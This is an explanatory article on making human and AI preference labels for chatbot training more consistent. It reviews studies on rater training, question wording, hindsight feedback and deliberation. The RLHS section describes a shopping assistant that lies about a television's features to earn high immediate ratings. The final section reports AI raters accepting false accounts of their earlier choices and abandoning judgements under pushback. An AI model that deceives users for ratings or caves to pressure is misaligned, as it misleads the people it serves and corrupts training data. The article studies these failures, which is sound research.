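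An algorithm that learns from such choices has to assume a rule for how people make them. The most common rule, *partial return*, favours the clip with more points. Another, *regret*, favours the clip in which the van gives up fewer points compared with the best possible route. Suppose van A picks up two coins while driving away from the destination and van B heads straight for it. After three moves, A has −1 point and B has −3, so partial return favours A. But A can then finish with at most 43 points and B with at most 45, so regret favours B.

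The researchers tested three ways to make people follow one of these rules:

- They displayed each clip's points or regret beside it, without telling people to use the figures.
- They taught people to calculate the relevant quantity and gave them feedback on practice choices.
- They changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

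The table compares the share of choices that matched the intended rule in the control group and in the group that got the intervention.

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantities | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

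Displaying the quantities worked well, but it requires already knowing how many points everything is worth, which is what the algorithm is supposed to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this method as a proof of concept.

Training is more practical, but the experiment also changed the question. The control group chose the path they preferred, whereas people trained on partial return had to say which path had the highest score so far. That is closer to an arithmetic problem than a preference, so some of the improvement may come from the wording. Trained people also answered "can't tell" less often, on 3 of 500 pairs after learning partial return and 9 after learning regret, compared with 27 in the control group.

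The new game replaced the van with a spaceship and changed the points. People trained on partial return applied that rule in the new game, but people trained on regret followed theirs no more often than the control group did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to mental fatigue from learning a difficult calculation and then a second game. The regret group found it harder to focus, but their average rating was 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), which is weak evidence of fatigue. Their lower confidence in calculating regret (4.6 out of 7, against 6.0 for partial return) is a more convincing explanation. The control group already followed regret 73% of the time, which also left less room for improvement.

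This failure matters because chatbot raters constantly switch topics. Someone who learns a rule on travel questions may not apply it to medical ones, so a developer should test trained raters on topics that the training didn't cover.

Rewording the question is the easiest intervention and had the weakest effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, neither new question significantly moved choices towards its intended rule. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly moved choices towards regret instead. Developers should test a new wording before adopting it, because its effect can be hard to predict.

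Apart from the test of displayed quantities, these experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the significance tests treated each person's 50 or so choices as independent. The ten-point effect of rewording could be due in large part to a few people. The researchers removed 33 of 60 people from the main rewording experiment and 19 of 49 from the first training experiment for misunderstanding the game or choosing an obviously terrible clip, so the results come from people who understood the task well.

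### Fitting people to the algorithm

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they try to change only how people express what they want, not what they want. This is their reply to the reasonable worry that the algorithm should adapt to people instead. They can defend the claim in their game because everyone learned the same point values, and the algorithm generally recovered those values better from the influenced choices. The main exception was training on partial return, where they think the data lacked certain informative pairs.

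Nobody can write a comparable list of points for comforting a bereaved person. If a developer trains raters to reward practical advice, the training might help them express a view they already hold, or it might replace that view, and their ratings would become more consistent in either case.

The study contains some evidence for this worry. People trained on partial return rated their agreement with their rule 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret, yet both groups followed their rule about equally often. So training can lead people to label consistently by a standard they only mildly agree with.

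No question is neutral. Even when asked only "Which do you prefer?", raters have to choose a rule for judging, and the developer has to guess which one they used. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat preference collection as a form of survey design and argue that companies disclose too little about it for outsiders to scrutinize. If developers published their questions and rater training, outsiders could at least see whose standard the labels reflect.

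Training raters to follow a rule is easiest to justify when the rule describes what users need, such as checking whether an answer is true. It is hardest to justify when a developer picks the rule because it suits the algorithm. Developers should also test the labels against something other than consistency, such as whether users solved their problem.

### Rating advice after seeing the result

Raters often have to predict how advice will turn out, and a chatbot can influence that prediction. *RLHS*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton, proposes showing raters a real or simulated outcome before they judge the advice.

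Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. The study gives a value of 1 to buying the cheapest suitable product, 0 to buying nothing and −1 to buying an unsuitable one. If a chatbot's false claim makes the shopper 90% sure that the cheapest television is suitable, buying it seems worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

An honest chatbot would lead her to buy nothing, which is worth 0. The lie scores 0.8 if she rates the conversation immediately and −1 if she rates it after discovering that the television is unsuitable, so only the later rating favors the honest answer.

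Liang and colleagues trained two shopping assistants on comparisons by a larger language model that played the customer. For one assistant, the simulated customer gave feedback straight after the conversation, while for the other it first learned whether the purchase met its requirement. The team then recruited 200 people, half for each assistant. Each person questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product was suitable, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the team used returns to measure regret.

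| Average result | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between a harmful assistant and a useful one. In an ordinary test–retest check, the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 would count as inconsistency, even though the second rating was better informed.

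This is strong evidence for delaying feedback when the outcome is easy to verify. It is weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because all the feedback used in training came from a language model. Delaying feedback also doesn't help much with poems or condolences, which have no comparable outcome to check. For a medical or financial question, the outcome might take years to appear and depend heavily on luck, so good advice could get a bad rating.

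Simulating outcomes avoids the wait. The simulation can be wrong, but the researchers argue on theoretical grounds that the assistant gains nothing by misleading the rater if the simulation doesn't depend on the assistant's claims. If the simulation took the claim about 8K resolution as true, misleading the rater would benefit the assistant again.

Raters who give feedback in hindsight have less to predict, but their state can still affect their answers. Someone can be tired or irritable when the television arrives, too. If that state is unrelated to the outcome, the developer still needs to repeat questions or record raters' states to detect its influence.

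### Does thinking harder make answers more stable?

Asking raters to consider explicit criteria before choosing might stop them from relying on whatever stands out. Wu recommends this kind of deliberation but didn't test it. No known study has measured whether it raises test–retest agreement on chatbot responses.

*DMoERM* (2024) provides the closest evidence on AI training labels. It randomly divided 200 pairs of creative texts into two groups. For one group, three raters chose the better text directly. For the other, they scored how well each text followed the request, then its expressiveness, readability, richness and logic, before choosing. The raters agreed with one another more when they scored the criteria first.

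That result could mean that the criteria helped people judge, or that they gave everyone the same narrow definition of good writing. A shared checklist could increase agreement by making all the raters overlook the same thing, such as originality. The result also doesn't show that any one rater would give the same answer next week.

In consumer research, however, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009) report five experiments in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* in which deliberating made people's preferences less consistent. They attribute this to people weighing the same information differently each time they think it through. According to a Kellogg Insight summary (2010), deliberation made no difference when there was little information to consider.

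Both findings could be true. Open-ended reflection gives a rater more chances to change which qualities count, while a fixed list of criteria might keep them the same. But the consumer studies didn't involve chatbot responses, and their results don't justify telling raters to trust their first impression. A rater who never checks the facts could consistently prefer false answers that sound confident.

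A developer could test this directly with a small experiment, randomly assigning raters to choose immediately, reflect freely or score fixed criteria first, then having them judge the same pairs again a week later. Detecting a rise in agreement between the two rounds from 68% to 78% would take roughly 300 repeated pairs per group, or somewhat more after allowing for differences between raters. Including some responses with known factual errors would show whether any gain in consistency came with a loss of accuracy.

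Developers should also be careful about showing raters reasons written by a language model. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that such arguments changed people's ratings of how plausible an answer was. If raters all read the same model's analysis before choosing, they may agree more because of it, and may also make the same mistakes.

### Do AI raters escape the problem?

AI raters' answers can depend on context, even without human influences such as hunger. Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of responses. For each pair, the model chose a response and explained its choice. In a follow-up message, Wu calmly thanked the model for choosing the other response and asked it to elaborate.

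Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. But the models could still see their original explanations, which made the false account easy to detect. When Wu had them choose without giving an explanation, four models accepted it significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost always detected the false account in both versions.

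Open disagreement was much more effective. Wu correctly stated which response the model had chosen, said that the other was much better and suggested that it reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. (Wu excluded two models because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false account of their choice.)

An AI rater normally labels a pair in one step and nobody argues with it afterwards, so the 91% figure doesn't mean that nine in ten AI labels are unreliable. Wu also didn't put human raters under the same pressure, so the test can't show whether humans or AI raters are more easily swayed. The result matters most when a prompt hints at the developer's preferred answer, or when several models discuss a pair before labelling it.

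Wu also reports that models accepted the false account more often when their original preference was weak. But he counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label in the dataset. A model can disagree with a person and still have a strong preference, so this finding may have little to do with close calls.

Repeating a question is a poor test of an AI judge. Many models give nearly the same answer to an identical prompt when the developer turns off random sampling, and a judge biased towards long answers will repeat that bias every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) separates consistency from reliability in its study of two AI judges that run on local computers. Nine people rated the same 300 responses, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967, so inconsistency among the people can't explain much of any disagreement between them and the judges.

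Agreement between different models isn't enough either. *TaP* (2025) compared labels on 300 prompts and found that AI raters agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, and people nearly 80% of the time. Agreement between people and models was around 80%, and reached 90% in the best case. The paper concludes that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. That is plausible for its data, but models with similar training could also agree because they share the same biases. In the memory study, GPT-5.2 chose personalized responses far more often than did the people whose information those responses used, and asking it again might not have exposed this.

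Wu tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The leading models of late 2026 are considerably more capable, and no known study has repeated his test on them. They may be better at keeping track of their choices, but they could still abandon a correct judgement when a user objects.

One clear advantage of AI raters is that developers can test them far more thoroughly than they can test people. A developer can submit every pair in both orders and in several wordings without boredom or memory of earlier answers affecting the results. People can then judge the pairs on which the model's answers differ, along with a random sample of the rest to catch consistent errors.
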